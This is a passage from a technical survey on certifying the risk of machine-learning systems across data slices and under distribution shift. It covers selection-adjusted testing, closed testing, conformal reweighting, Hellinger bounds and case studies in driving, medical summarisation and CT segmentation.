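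The tester needs an exact description of the selection rule, and Neufeld and colleagues say that unrecorded, ad hoc exploration is unlikely to qualify. For a certificate, this practical obstacle seems more important than the dispute.

*Data fission* (Leiner, Duan and colleagues, 2023) adds noise to split each observation into two parts, one for selection and one for inference, so nobody has to describe the rule for choosing slices. For pass-or-fail tests, the tester flips each result with a known probability, such as 20%. The developer sees only the noisy results and may use them to choose slices in any way. The tester then judges the chosen slices on the true results, allowing for what the noisy ones already revealed.

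At a true risk of 10%, 2.7% of apparent passes are really failures, and 31% of apparent failures are real. About three of the 100 slices will have three or fewer apparent failures. If one of them has exactly three, the probability that all 30 of its true results are passes is 16%, compared with 4.2% for a slice chosen before seeing the data. Thirty true passes in that slice are therefore not enough to certify it at a 10% limit.

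Unlike sample splitting, fission gives both stages some information about every test, which helps when a slice has only a few important cases. But the noise makes the search less accurate, and when losses vary in degree, the tester has to know the distribution of the errors.

### Counting unsafe slices in any chosen set

*Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (Goeman and Solari, 2011) describes a method that lets the user pick any set of hypotheses after seeing the data and then calculate how many of the choices could be wrong. For certificates, this gives an upper limit on the number of unsafe slices in the chosen set. Controlling the false discovery rate does not allow this freedom. If a developer picks favourites from a list certified with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at level q, the false discovery rate among the favourites can exceed q.

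*Closed testing* gives an upper limit on the number of unsafe slices in a chosen set. For every possible group of slices, the tester tests the hypothesis that all the slices in the group are unsafe. A rejection counts only if the tester also rejects this hypothesis for every larger group that contains the first one. The limit is the size of the largest subset of the chosen set without a rejection that counts.

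Suppose there are three slices and a 10% risk limit. Slice A has 60 tests and slices B and C have 20 each, all without a failure. At δ = 5%, rejecting the hypothesis that every slice in a group is unsafe requires at least 29 clean tests. Every group has enough except B alone and C alone. The tester can therefore certify A and say that at most one of B and C is unsafe, but can't certify either B or C individually.

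The developer may choose freely because all the limits depend on one test. Let T be the group of all slices that are truly unsafe. The test for T makes a false rejection with probability at most δ. If it does not reject T, no rejection of a group inside T counts, because T contains that group. The unsafe slices in any chosen set form such a group, so their number is within the limit for that set. All the limits therefore hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, without a further correction.

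In the opening example, the four clean slices easily pass their own test at a 10% limit. But the tester also has to reject the hypothesis that all 100 slices are unsafe, and about 300 of the 3,000 tests on those slices failed. A 10% risk would produce about that many failures, so the tester usually can't reject the hypothesis, and the method can't rule out that all four slices are unsafe.

The result is a count, which doesn't measure how high the risk is in an unsafe slice. If at most one of two equally common slices is unsafe, their average risk could still be as high as 55%. The number of groups also doubles with each additional slice, so long lists need computational shortcuts. *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2016) extends the approach to large numbers of hypotheses.

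Closed testing also needs a finite list of slices, fixed in advance. Heller (2011), in *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"*, raises the harder case where the analyst does not know the candidates at the start.

### Restricting the system to where it works

A developer may drop bad slices, since restricting a system to the conditions where it works is good engineering. For example, a car maker that finds its system unreliable in snow should disable it in snow. Such a restriction can make the system much safer when the slices really differ. The developer may use any evidence to choose the restriction, including old test results. But the restricted system is a new system, and its certificate has to come from data that played no part in the choice.

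The developer doesn't always need a separate dataset to choose a slice. In *Chiseling* (Cheng, Spector and Janson, 2025), the analyst starts with the whole input space and cuts parts away. The analyst reveals the results from each part only after removing it, and uses only revealed results to decide where to cut next, so the hidden results still behave like a fresh random sample from the region that remains. At each stage, the analyst may use part of the error budget to test that region, and stops when a test succeeds.

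For pass-or-fail outcomes, the method requires only that the data are independent draws from one distribution, and its error guarantee holds at any sample size. In simulations and a real survey experiment, the method found better regions than others with comparable guarantees. In the opening example, the developer could remove slices one by one, but the remaining slices would still fail about 10% of their tests, because the developer could not see which ones had been lucky. The guarantee covers only the average risk in the final region, so the region could still contain a bad slice.

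### Who declares the family

Every method that relies on a declared family of slices depends on when and how that family was declared. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes a correction for choosing a patient subgroup from a list of candidates. When the list itself came from the data, the correction is valid only conditional on that list, so it accounts for the choice among the candidates but not for the search that produced them.

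Under the audit protocol in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), the auditor either uses predefined slices or learns them from separate discovery data and freezes them before an independent audit.

A developer has an incentive to declare the family of slices only after seeing the results, so a regulator or independent tester is better placed to hold the declaration. The developer could submit the list of slices, the permitted merges and the statistical method before receiving any certification results. It would then not need to record its earlier exploration, because that exploration could not have used the certification data.

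Without such an arrangement, an auditor can't tell from the certificate whether the developer named the four slices in advance or picked them from 100 after seeing the results. Either way, the certificate reports four slices and 120 clean tests. The auditor can ask for the full test log, including the 2,880 tests in the other slices, but has to trust that the developer left nothing out.

New tests are harder to evade. If an auditor runs 120 more tests in the four slices and the true risk is 10%, there is about a 96% chance that at least seven will fail. If the true risk is 2.5%, that chance is only about 3%. Seven or more failures would therefore be good reason to withdraw the certificate, though they would not prove that the developer had searched for clean slices.

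## When the mix of slices changes in deployment

The best reason to certify slices separately is that their shares of traffic can change, which is called mix shift. A pooled certificate covers only the mix in the test data, whereas a set of slice certificates can cover every possible mix at once.

### One set of bounds for every mix

Suppose the slices do not overlap, and that with probability at least 1 − δ, every slice's risk R_j is at most its upper bound U_j. In deployment, slice j has a new traffic share w′_j, and a share w′_0 of inputs belongs to no slice. If nothing has changed inside the slices, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every new mix satisfies

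overall risk ≤ Σ w′_j U_j + w′_0.

This is the earlier bound for an incomplete list of slices, with the new shares in place of the old ones. It holds for any shares as long as every R_j is at most U_j. Whether this condition is met depends only on the test data, so the bound holds for all mixes at once with the same probability. The new mix can depend on the test results, for instance if customers read them and then use the system mainly for the topics where it scored best.

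In the following example, a tester draws 3,000 driving situations at random from summer traffic. The upper bounds use Bonferroni's rule to keep the chance that any of them is wrong at or below 5%.

| Slice | Summer share | Winter share | True risk | Failures / tests | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80% | 50% | 0.5% | 12 / 2,400 | 0.9% |
| Dusk | 15% | 20% | 2% | 9 / 450 | 3.9% |
| Night | 5% | 30% | 10% | 15 / 150 | 16.5% |

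The 36 failures give a pooled upper bound of 1.6%, which is above the true summer risk of 1.2%. In winter the true risk rises to 3.65%, more than twice the pooled bound. The slice bounds give a limit of 6.2% for the winter mix, which is still above the true risk.

The extra protection makes the summer bound looser, at 2.1% instead of 1.6%. Most of the winter bound comes from the night slice, which had only 150 tests. If the tester had drawn 1,000 tests from each slice and seen the same failure rates, the winter bound would be 4.9% and the summer bound would still be 2.1%. A developer who expects the mix to change should therefore give rare, risky slices a larger share of the tests than they have of current traffic.

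If the developer knows nothing about the future mix, the only safe limit is the highest slice bound, here 16.5%. If the developer knows that night driving will never exceed 30% of traffic and dusk will never exceed 20%, the limit falls to 6.2%.

### Checking the premises

The argument needs slices that do not overlap. Suppose a developer certifies two overlapping slices, "city" and "rain". In a wet autumn, a larger share of city driving happens in the rain, so the bound for the city slice may fail. Splitting the slices into non-overlapping atoms, such as "city with rain", solves this but requires tests in every atom.

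The bounds also have to hold simultaneously, because traffic could move to the slices whose bounds are too low. Guarantees that hold only on average over calibration datasets have a similar weakness. Suppose the calibration data leaves each of two slices, independently, with a risk of either zero or 10%, with equal probability. Each slice's risk averages 5%, and so does the risk of any mix fixed in advance. But if all the traffic moves to whichever slice turned out worse, the average risk is 7.5%.

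The hardest assumption to check is that the risk within each slice stays the same in deployment. A "rain" slice contains both drizzle and downpours, so moving to a region with heavier rain may raise the slice's risk. Narrower slices reduce this problem, but each one needs its own tests.

The last premise is that the developer accounts for all the traffic. If the uncovered share of traffic w′_0 grows from 1% to 5%, the bound rises by up to four percentage points even if every slice is safe. The developer can measure this share, and the rest of the new mix, without knowing whether the system's answers were right.

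### How far a shift can move the risk

When the slices cover all inputs and stay the same inside, the exact change in overall risk is

R′ − R = Σ (w′_j − w_j) R_j.

In the driving example, day contributes −0.15 percentage points, dusk 0.1 and night 2.5, for a total of 2.45.

A simpler limit uses the share of traffic that has to move between slices to turn the old mix into the new one. This share is s = ½ Σ |w′_j − w_j|. Moving an input from one slice to another changes its risk by at most the gap between the riskiest and safest slices, so

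|R′ − R| ≤ s × (highest R_j − lowest R_j).

Here 30% of the traffic moves and the gap is 9.5 points, so the risk can change by at most 2.85 points.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives an example with an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, and with that mix accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers measured correctly, but on mixes that customers would not encounter.

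The gap between slices can be much larger. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, simulated four groups, two of which made up 90% of the training data. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, had an average accuracy of about 66% across the groups but only 31% in the worst one. If all deployment traffic came from that group, accuracy would be about 35 points lower than with an equal mix. The researchers adapted the model to do better on its worst groups, which substantially raised worst-group accuracy on five benchmarks and kept average accuracy competitive. A developer who cannot control the mix can use this kind of training to make overall accuracy depend less on it.

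A pooled bound is still useful after a shift if the developer knows how much each slice's share has grown. If no slice's share grows by more than a factor of ρ, then w′_j R_j ≤ ρ w_j R_j for every slice, so the new overall risk is at most ρ times the old one. In the example, night driving's share grows sixfold, so the pooled bound rises from 1.6% to 9.5%, which is worse than the 6.2% from the slice bounds. But if all 3,000 tests had passed, the scaled pooled bound would be 0.6%, lower than the 1.1% from the slice bounds because it needs no correction for the number of slices. The tester must choose between the two methods before seeing the results.

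### Reweighting to a known mix

A tester who knows the new mix in advance can do better than a bound for every mix. They multiply each slice's observed failure rate by its new share, add the results, and compute a single margin for sampling error. In the driving example, the reweighted winter estimate is 3.65% and the 95% upper bound is about 4.9%, compared with 6.2% from the simultaneous bounds. (This margin relies on a normal approximation, which is unreliable when failures are rare.)

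The same idea works for choosing a conformal threshold. In *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024) give each of the n_j calibration examples in slice j a weight of w′_j/n_j, so that the weights in each slice add up to its new traffic share. The threshold is the lowest score for which the examples scoring at or below it have a total weight of at least 1 − α. The method needs the new shares, but the system does not have to identify each new input's slice.

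On average over calibration sets, the prediction sets contain the right answer with probability at least

1 − α − max_j (w′_j/n_j).

The proof uses exchangeability within each slice. A new example from slice j could swap places with any of that slice's calibration examples, and each swap would move a weight of only w′_j/n_j. The new example therefore behaves almost like one of the calibration examples, and at least 1 − α of their weight lies at or below the threshold.

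Suppose the calibration set has 200 day, 100 dusk and 50 night examples, and the new mix is the winter mix. Each night example has the largest weight, 0.30/50, or 0.6%, so a 90% target guarantees at least 89.4% coverage.

The method also works with many small slices. With 100 equally common slices and ten calibration examples in each, the possible loss is only 0.1 percentage points, even though a slice with ten examples would be too small to calibrate separately at a 5% risk limit. But the guarantee is pooled over the new mix, so an individual slice may do much worse.

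If the developer estimates the new mix from m random unlabelled inputs, the guarantee falls by at most another 1/(m + 1), or about 0.5 percentage points for 200 inputs. But if slices with no calibration data make up more than a fraction α of the new traffic, no method for predicting numerical values can guarantee 1 − α coverage for all distributions unless its intervals have infinite average length.

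Bhattacharyya and Barber tested the method only on simulated data, with 5 to 50 groups and a coverage target of 80%. In one deliberately difficult case, one group had a single calibration example and the others had 100 each. Coverage was about as poor as when every group had only one example, and it was well below target when there were few groups. In a similar worst case with five groups, the formula gives exactly 70% coverage because the smallest group's scores lie right at the threshold, which the researchers consider unlikely in practice. With many groups, coverage was close to 80% in all the simulations.

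Developers may not know the new mix of slices or which slice each input comes from. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes a method that uses a second model to estimate the probability that an input comes from each slice, then sets the weights from these probabilities. The coverage guarantee requires the second model to be the best possible classifier of slices, which a developer cannot verify in practice.

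### Operational profiles

Software engineers reweighted test results long before conformal prediction became popular. They call the expected distribution of inputs in use the *operational profile*. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, apply it to very small slices, called cells:

1. Divide the input space into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
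2. Estimate from existing data how often inputs will fall in each cell.
3. Sample inputs within each cell and measure how often the classifier is wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its expected traffic share and add the results.

The researchers tried this on points in a square, on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and on CIFAR-10 (small photographs):

| Data | Error on ordinary test set | Average cell failure rate, unweighted | Failure rate weighted by profile |
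|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| MNIST | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

Weighting by the profile reduced the MNIST failure rate to about a third of the unweighted rate. For the points, it raised the rate because the classifier made most of its mistakes in a part of the square where inputs were frequent.

The result for the points is questionable. If the ordinary test set represents real use, its error rate and the weighted rate estimate the same quantity, yet the test set's error rate is more than three times as high. One possible reason is that many cells contain no labelled data. For these cells, the method treats the classifier's most common answer as correct, so a cell where the classifier is consistently wrong appears to have almost no errors.

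Images have too many possible cells to test, so the researchers compressed the images and evaluated only the most common cells. They suggest continuing until the tested cells cover, say, 99% of the profile and assuming that all other inputs fail, which adds one percentage point to the risk. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the method and builds it into safety arguments for underwater and ground vehicles.

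### Adding uncertainty about exposure

The traffic shares in a profile are estimates too. If the estimates of shares and failure rates are all independent, Zhao and colleagues' formula for the variance of the overall risk is

Var(R) = Σ [R_j² Var(w_j) + w_j² Var(R_j) + Var(w_j) Var(R_j)].

The first term comes from uncertainty about exposure and the second from uncertainty about failure. The third is usually small.

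Suppose the developer in the driving example estimated the winter mix from only 50 random driving situations. Including the uncertainty in that estimate raises the approximate 95% upper bound from 4.9% to 5.3%. More testing would reduce only the uncertainty about failure rates, so even unlimited tests would lower the bound only to 4.7%.

A stricter method splits the error budget between the two sources. If each gets half, observing 15 night situations out of 50 bounds the night share at about 45%. Treating all the remaining traffic as dusk traffic then gives an overall bound of about 10%. The developer could lower this bound by observing more winter traffic, which requires no labels.

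The independence assumption is never exactly true, because traffic shares have to add up to 1. If the shares come from a simple random sample, this dependence makes the formula overstate the uncertainty, which is safe. Errors that affect many failure rates at once, such as those from a lenient grader, make the formula understate the uncertainty.

The published bounds for the points also need checking. The unrounded estimate is 0.4891%, and the reported 97.5% upper bound is 0.4899%. These figures fit the researchers' formula only if the value they label the variance, 0.000004, is actually the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the upper bound should be about 0.88%.

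Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, track uncertainty about both failure rates and the mix of driving situations as data arrive from vehicles in use. They divide driving into situations, such as a dry, calm day, and assume that the failure rate within each is roughly stable. For each situation, the method records how much evidence supports safe behaviour, how much contradicts it, and how much uncertainty remains. With the usual settings, this uncertainty is 2/(n + 2) after n observations, or 20% after eight and 1% after 198. The method then weights the situations by beliefs about how often they occur, which have their own uncertainty. The results are Bayesian, so they depend on prior assumptions and do not guarantee a fixed limit on the probability of error.

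Herd and colleagues estimate how common each situation is by multiplying the probabilities of its separate conditions. If it rains 20% of the time and 30% of driving is at night, they would estimate that 6% of driving happens on rainy nights. The true share could be anything from zero to 20%, because rain and darkness may be related. If the system fails on 10% of rainy nights, those nights could add up to two percentage points to the overall risk instead of 0.6. To account for this, Wiesbrock has engineers describe how conditions depend on one another, then calculates the joint probabilities.

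### Exposure in vehicle testing

Tests of automated vehicles often use chosen scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. Testers can infer little about overall risk from the results until they account for *exposure*, which is how often each scenario occurs on the road. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) proposes multiplying each scenario's crash probability by its exposure and by the severity of the crash, then adding the products for all scenarios. The exposure estimates come from data from vehicles that drive long distances.

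*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weighted sum without the severity. It also compares scenario-based testing with ordinary driving as ways to find faults. Suppose a car has one fault that affects 0.1% of all driving situations, all within one of ten scenario types. A thousand random situations would reveal it 63% of the time. If that scenario type makes up 1% of driving, 100 tests of each type would almost certainly reveal the fault. If it makes up half of driving, the same tests would reveal the fault only 18% of the time. Neither approach is always better, and the paper leaves open how to handle profiles that change with new roads and roadworks.

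In *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Myers and Saigol (2020) set a limit for each scenario based on how often it occurs. If a regulator tolerates λ severe outcomes per hour and a scenario occurs e times per hour, the acceptable failure rate per occurrence is λ/e. If the scenario becomes ten times as common, its limit becomes ten times as strict, so an old certificate may no longer be sufficient even though the car has not changed.

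The example sets a limit of one severe outcome in ten million tests. A vehicle exactly at this limit would pass ten million simulated tests in a row 37% of the time, so passing that many does not establish safety. It would take about 30 million tests without a severe outcome to show with 95% confidence that a vehicle is within the limit.

This approach limits each scenario separately. If 1,000 scenarios each produce severe outcomes at the tolerated rate λ, the vehicle as a whole produces them at 1,000λ. A regulator who wants to limit the total therefore needs a risk budget.

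### Operational logs with missing detail

Records from real use can also leave out what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a vehicle's driving. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. Salako and Muhammad consider all prior beliefs that fit the assessor's evidence and report the lowest resulting confidence that the monitor is safe enough.

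If the monitor never fails, it makes no difference whether the log records the type of failure. But if it fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions and the log omits the type, about ten billion more correct decisions appear to restore 95% confidence. If the log includes the type, the assessor needs about ten trillion, because a sceptic may believe a good monitor almost never fails in that particular way, so one such failure is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. Under weaker prior assumptions, no amount of further success restores confidence. An assessor with an incomplete log can stay cautious by calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest.

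The analysis assumes a stable operational profile and a fixed slice. When the mix changes, a log that doesn't distinguish types of failure causes a further problem. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of dangers and intervenes unnecessarily in 0.1% of safe situations. If dangerous situations rise from 1% to 5% of the total, missed dangers become five times as common, but the overall failure rate rises only from 0.109% to 0.145%. A tester can predict this change by reweighting the results for dangerous and safe situations, but only if the log records which situations were dangerous and how the monitor responded.

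## When inputs or outcomes change inside a slice

Reweighting the slices for a new mix works only if conditions within each slice stay the same. In the driving example, the night slice has a true risk of 10% and an upper bound of 16.5%. Suppose 80% of the night tests took place on lit roads, where the risk is 5%, and 20% on unlit roads, where it is 30%. If the developer sells the car in a region where half of night driving is on unlit roads, the night risk there is 17.5%. This exceeds the upper bound, so the certificate no longer holds, even though the risk on each kind of road is unchanged.

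If the inputs in a slice change but the outcome for a given input does not, the change is called a covariate shift. A developer who knows exactly how the inputs have changed can repair the certificate without new labels, while one who knows only how large the change can be gets a looser bound. If the outcomes for given inputs have changed too, the developer usually has to collect new labels.

### Weighting each test

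Let p(x) be the share of input x in the tests and q(x) its share in deployment. The *density ratio*, w(x) = q(x)/p(x), is the number of times as common the input has become. If r(x) is the chance of failure on input x, the deployment risk is

Σ q(x) r(x) = Σ p(x) w(x) r(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the test distribution, so the tester can estimate it by multiplying each test result by its weight and averaging the products. In the example, lit roads have a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and unlit roads have a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The weighted risk is 0.8 × 0.625 × 5% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 30% = 17.5%, which is the correct value.

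The equation requires that r(x) be the same in testing and deployment, and that every deployment input could have occurred in the tests. If no test took place in snow, weighting the test results cannot account for deployment in snow.

*High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) uses this equation to extend Learn-then-Test. The extended method tests whether the weighted average loss exceeds α. Because this average equals the deployment risk, the resulting p-value is also valid for the deployment risk, and the rest of Learn-then-Test is unchanged.

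The binomial test no longer works, because a failure now counts as w(x) instead of 1. The researchers use a betting test similar to an e-value. If B is the largest possible weight and L is the loss on a test, the tester starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each test by

1 − ν(wL − α)/B,

where ν is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier results. If the deployment risk is above α, the stake does not grow on average, so it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. To test the risk in a single slice, the tester replaces the loss on every example outside the slice with α. Those examples then count neither for nor against the system.

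Tibshirani and colleagues had already adapted split conformal prediction in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). The ordinary proof says that the new example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 examples. Under covariate shift, imagine the n calibration examples and the new one in a shuffled pile. The probability that example i is the new one is proportional to q(x_i) multiplied by p(x_j) for every other example j. That product equals w(x_i) multiplied by p for all n + 1 examples, and the second factor is the same whichever example is new. So example i is the new one with probability

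w(x_i) / (sum of all n + 1 weights).

The threshold is the lowest score for which the calibration examples at or below it have at least 1 − α of the total weight, where the total includes the new input's weight. Coverage, averaged over calibration sets, is then at least 1 − α.

For instance, suppose there are 99 calibration examples with a weight of 1 each, and the target is 90%. If the new input also has a weight of 1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, as before. If its weight is 5, the threshold is the 94th smallest. If its weight is 12, it has 10.8% of the total weight. The calibration examples then have less than 90%, so the method returns every possible answer.

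### What large weights cost

When a few tests have very large weights, they largely determine the result. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is roughly the number of equally weighted tests that would be as informative as the weighted ones.

Testers can also use *rejection sampling*, which keeps each test with probability w(x)/B. The remaining tests follow the deployment distribution, so Clopper-Pearson bounds work again, but on average only n/B tests remain. The table shows the cost for 3,000 tests when one kind of input makes up half of deployment traffic but was rarer in testing:

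| Share of that input in the tests | Largest weight | Effective sample size | Tests kept by rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 1,920 | 1,200 |
| 5% | 10 | 570 | 300 |
| 1% | 50 | 119 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 12 | 6 |

In the last row, only three of the 3,000 tests involved the input that now makes up half of the traffic.

Almeida and colleagues compared the two approaches on a fraud detector that had to keep its false positive rate below 5% with 95% confidence. They split bank data into customers with low, medium and high credit risk, with a pure covariate shift between the groups, then calibrated on two groups and deployed on the third. Without weights, the 95th percentile of the false positive rate for high-risk customers was about twice the limit. Both weighting methods kept the rate within the limit in nearly all cases, and direct weighting missed less fraud than rejection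 sampling.

The exception was the medium-risk group, where the rate was about 0.25 percentage points too high. The researchers attribute this to errors in the weights, which they had to estimate from unlabelled data. Their guarantee assumes these estimates are accurate. If a developer can't estimate the weights but can list the features that may change, the regression method of Gibbs and colleagues covers every shift that a weighted sum of those features can describe.

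In a second experiment, the model classified images in six styles, such as sketches and paintings. The tester calibrated on all six styles together and deployed on one, allowing at most 10% of prediction sets to omit the right answer. The weighted methods met this limit for only two styles, though they brought the risk closer to it for the other four. The researchers conclude that the covariate shift assumption was false, since the same image features could go with different labels in different styles. They also warn that a more efficient method can make such violations worse, because it leaves less spare margin that might have hidden them.

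### Limiting a shift of unknown form

A developer may not know how the inputs will change but may be able to limit how much they change. The simplest assumption is that no input becomes more than ρ times as common in deployment as it was in testing. Deployment traffic can then concentrate on any part of the slice that contains at least 1/ρ of the test distribution, so the tester needs a bound for the worst subpopulation of that size.

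In the night slice, the worst half consists of all the unlit roads, which make up 20% of the slice, and enough lit roads to make up another 30%. Its risk is (0.2 × 30% + 0.3 × 5%)/0.5, or 15%. The tester needs to know the risk on each kind of road to calculate this. If they know only the slice's overall risk R, the limit is ρR, or 20%, just as for a change in the mix of slices.

Under this assumption, a tester has to certify the slice at 5%/ρ to guarantee a deployment risk of at most 5%. At 95% confidence, that takes 119 clean tests for ρ = 2, 299 for ρ = 5 and 598 for ρ = 10, compared with 59 if nothing changes.

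Another measure of shift is the *Hellinger distance*, H, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. It is defined by

H² = 1 − Σ √(p × q),

where the sum runs over all combinations of input and outcome. The sum measures how much the two distributions overlap. Merging the combinations into just two events, failure and success, cannot reduce the overlap. The new risk R′ therefore has to satisfy

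√(R R′) + √((1 − R)(1 − R′)) ≥ 1 − H².

Solving for the largest R′ gives:

| Risk in testing | H = 0.05 | H = 0.1 | H = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 5.7% | 14.0% |
| 5% | 8.5% | 12.9% | 23.8% |

To guarantee a deployment risk of at most 5% with H = 0.1, the tester must show that the test risk is at most 0.7%, which takes 425 clean tests. With H = 0.2, no amount of testing is enough, because even a system that never failed in testing could have a deployment risk of 7.8%. Since H covers outcomes as well as inputs, the bound also holds under outcome shift, as long as the total change stays within the limit.

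*Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang et al., 2022) applies Hellinger limits inside each slice. When the mix changes too, this gives a much tighter bound than one limit for all traffic. In the earlier driving example, the change from the summer to the winter mix alone has a Hellinger distance of 0.27. With a pooled summer risk of 1.2%, that distance allows a winter risk of 22%, while the slice bounds gave 6.2%. If the developer treats the mix separately, the Hellinger limit only has to cover changes within the slices.

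### Where the limit comes from

All of these bounds depend on a number that the original tests cannot supply. Unlabelled deployment data can help with the inputs. For example, a car maker can measure how much night driving takes place on unlit roads. But these data cover only the features that someone thought to record, and they do not include outcomes.

A developer could also measure how much traffic differed between earlier years or between hospitals and allow for a larger difference, but the next change may be larger still. A limit that the developer enforces is more reliable than one based on a forecast. For example, if the car maker disables the system on unlit roads, those roads cannot become a larger share of the system's driving.

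A regulator also needs the distance put in concrete terms to judge it. In the night slice, a Hellinger distance of 0.1 corresponds to the share of unlit roads rising from 20% to 32%, if nothing else changes. The actual rise to 50% corresponds to a distance of 0.23. The certificate should state the assumed limit on this distance next to α and δ, since it matters as much as either.

### Staying within the limit by luck

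A system may still meet its limit after a shift if its risk was well below the limit before it. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that checks medical summaries written by a language model and shows clinicians source passages that the summary may have wrongly left out. With 95% confidence, the average share of important omissions that the system fails to show should be at most 15%.

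Bedi and colleagues calibrated the system on each of five datasets, including radiology reports and discharge summaries, and applied the thresholds unchanged to the other four. The risk stayed within 15% in 19 of these 20 transfers and was 15.5% in the other. They say the guarantee does not apply under such a shift, and they attribute these results to the spare margin, since the average risk without any transfer was only 2% to 10%.

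The system also flags sentences in the summary that the source does not support. A summary counts as a failure if even one such sentence goes unflagged. This part of the system had less margin on some datasets. On one collection of discharge summaries, its risk was 12.7% when the calibration and test documents were similar in length, and 17.5% when the researchers calibrated on short documents and tested on long ones. Longer documents offer more chances for an error. If each sentence independently has a 0.5% chance of containing an unflagged error, a 20-sentence summary fails 9.5% of the time and a 40-sentence summary 18.2% of the time.

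A developer can turn spare margin into a guarantee by stating which shifts it covers. If the upper bound from the tests is 5% and the limit is 15%, the limit still holds under any covariate shift that makes no input more than three times as common.

### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal an outcome shift

Suppose a chatbot that answers questions about medicines has a risk of 2%. One fifth of the questions concern the dose of a particular drug, and the chatbot answers all of them correctly. If doctors adopt a new recommended dose but the chatbot continues to give the old one, its risk rises to 22%, even though users ask the same questions and receive the same answers as before.

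Suppose the developer has the old labelled tests and any number of new, unlabelled questions and answers. These data have the same distribution in both worlds. If an alarm based on them has a 5% chance of going off in the first world, it also has a 5% chance in the second, where it is needed. An upper bound that is valid with 95% confidence in the second world has to be at least 22% in 95% of cases, so it must be that high equally often in the first world.

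Reweighting does not help because each question is as common as before, so every weight is 1. The developer needs new labels, outside information such as the announcement of the new dose, or an assumed limit on how many outcomes can change. If at most 3% of outcomes change from success to failure, the risk rises by at most three percentage points.

Priye and colleagues tested both kinds of change on classifiers that sort requests to a virtual assistant. The classifiers answer only when they are confident enough, and at least 90% of their answers should be right. In one set of experiments, the researchers increased the share of out-of-scope requests, which match none of the assistant's functions. They call this *label-prior shift* because the proportions of the classes change while the requests within each class stay the same. In another set, they turned some confident right answers into errors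 without changing the requests. They ran 30 repetitions with each of five trained models.

| Change | Response | Error rate among answers | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Keep the old thresholds | 24.7% | – |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight with the exact ratios | 6.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight with estimated ratios | 13.3% | 68.7% |
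| 5% outcome shift | Calibrate again with new labels | 8.7% | 51.7% |
| 10% outcome shift | Calibrate again with new labels | – | none |

With the old thresholds, precision (the share of answers that were right) fell to 0.753. Exact ratios brought the error rate back within the 10% limit, but the classifiers then answered fewer than half of the requests. With estimated ratios, they answered more, but the error rate stayed above the limit. A developer who uses estimated ratios therefore can't assume the guarantee holds again.

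New labels restored the certificate after the 5% outcome shift, but coverage fell by about half. After the 10% shift, no repetition produced a certificate, probably because about a tenth of even the most confident answers were now wrong. No threshold could then bring the error rate clearly below 10%, however many labels the developer collected.

### Organ thresholds at another hospital

Outside such experiments, developers often can't tell which kind of shift has occurred. In *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026) studied a model that outlines organs in CT scans. They set a separate threshold for each of 12 organs so that, with 90% confidence, the model would miss at most 10% of that organ's volume on average. For each organ, the model stayed within this limit in at least 95% of repeated tests on held-out scans from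 the same collection.

With the same thresholds, seven of the 12 organs exceeded the limit on 163 scans from a different collection. For the duodenum, the average share missed rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. Two of the five organs within the limit, the left and right adrenal glands, passed only because their threshold was zero, so the model labelled every point in the scan as part of the gland. Only the bladder, liver and stomach had both a useful threshold and an acceptable risk.

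With 59 calibration scans instead of 236, typically only two organs exceeded the limit after the transfer. A smaller sample requires a wider margin for chance, so the thresholds were more cautious. The liver's threshold, for example, fell from 0.892 to 0.614. The model therefore missed less of each organ but wrongly included more of the surrounding tissue. Comparing only the number of violations would be misleading, because it would favour the smaller calibration set despite this extra tissue.

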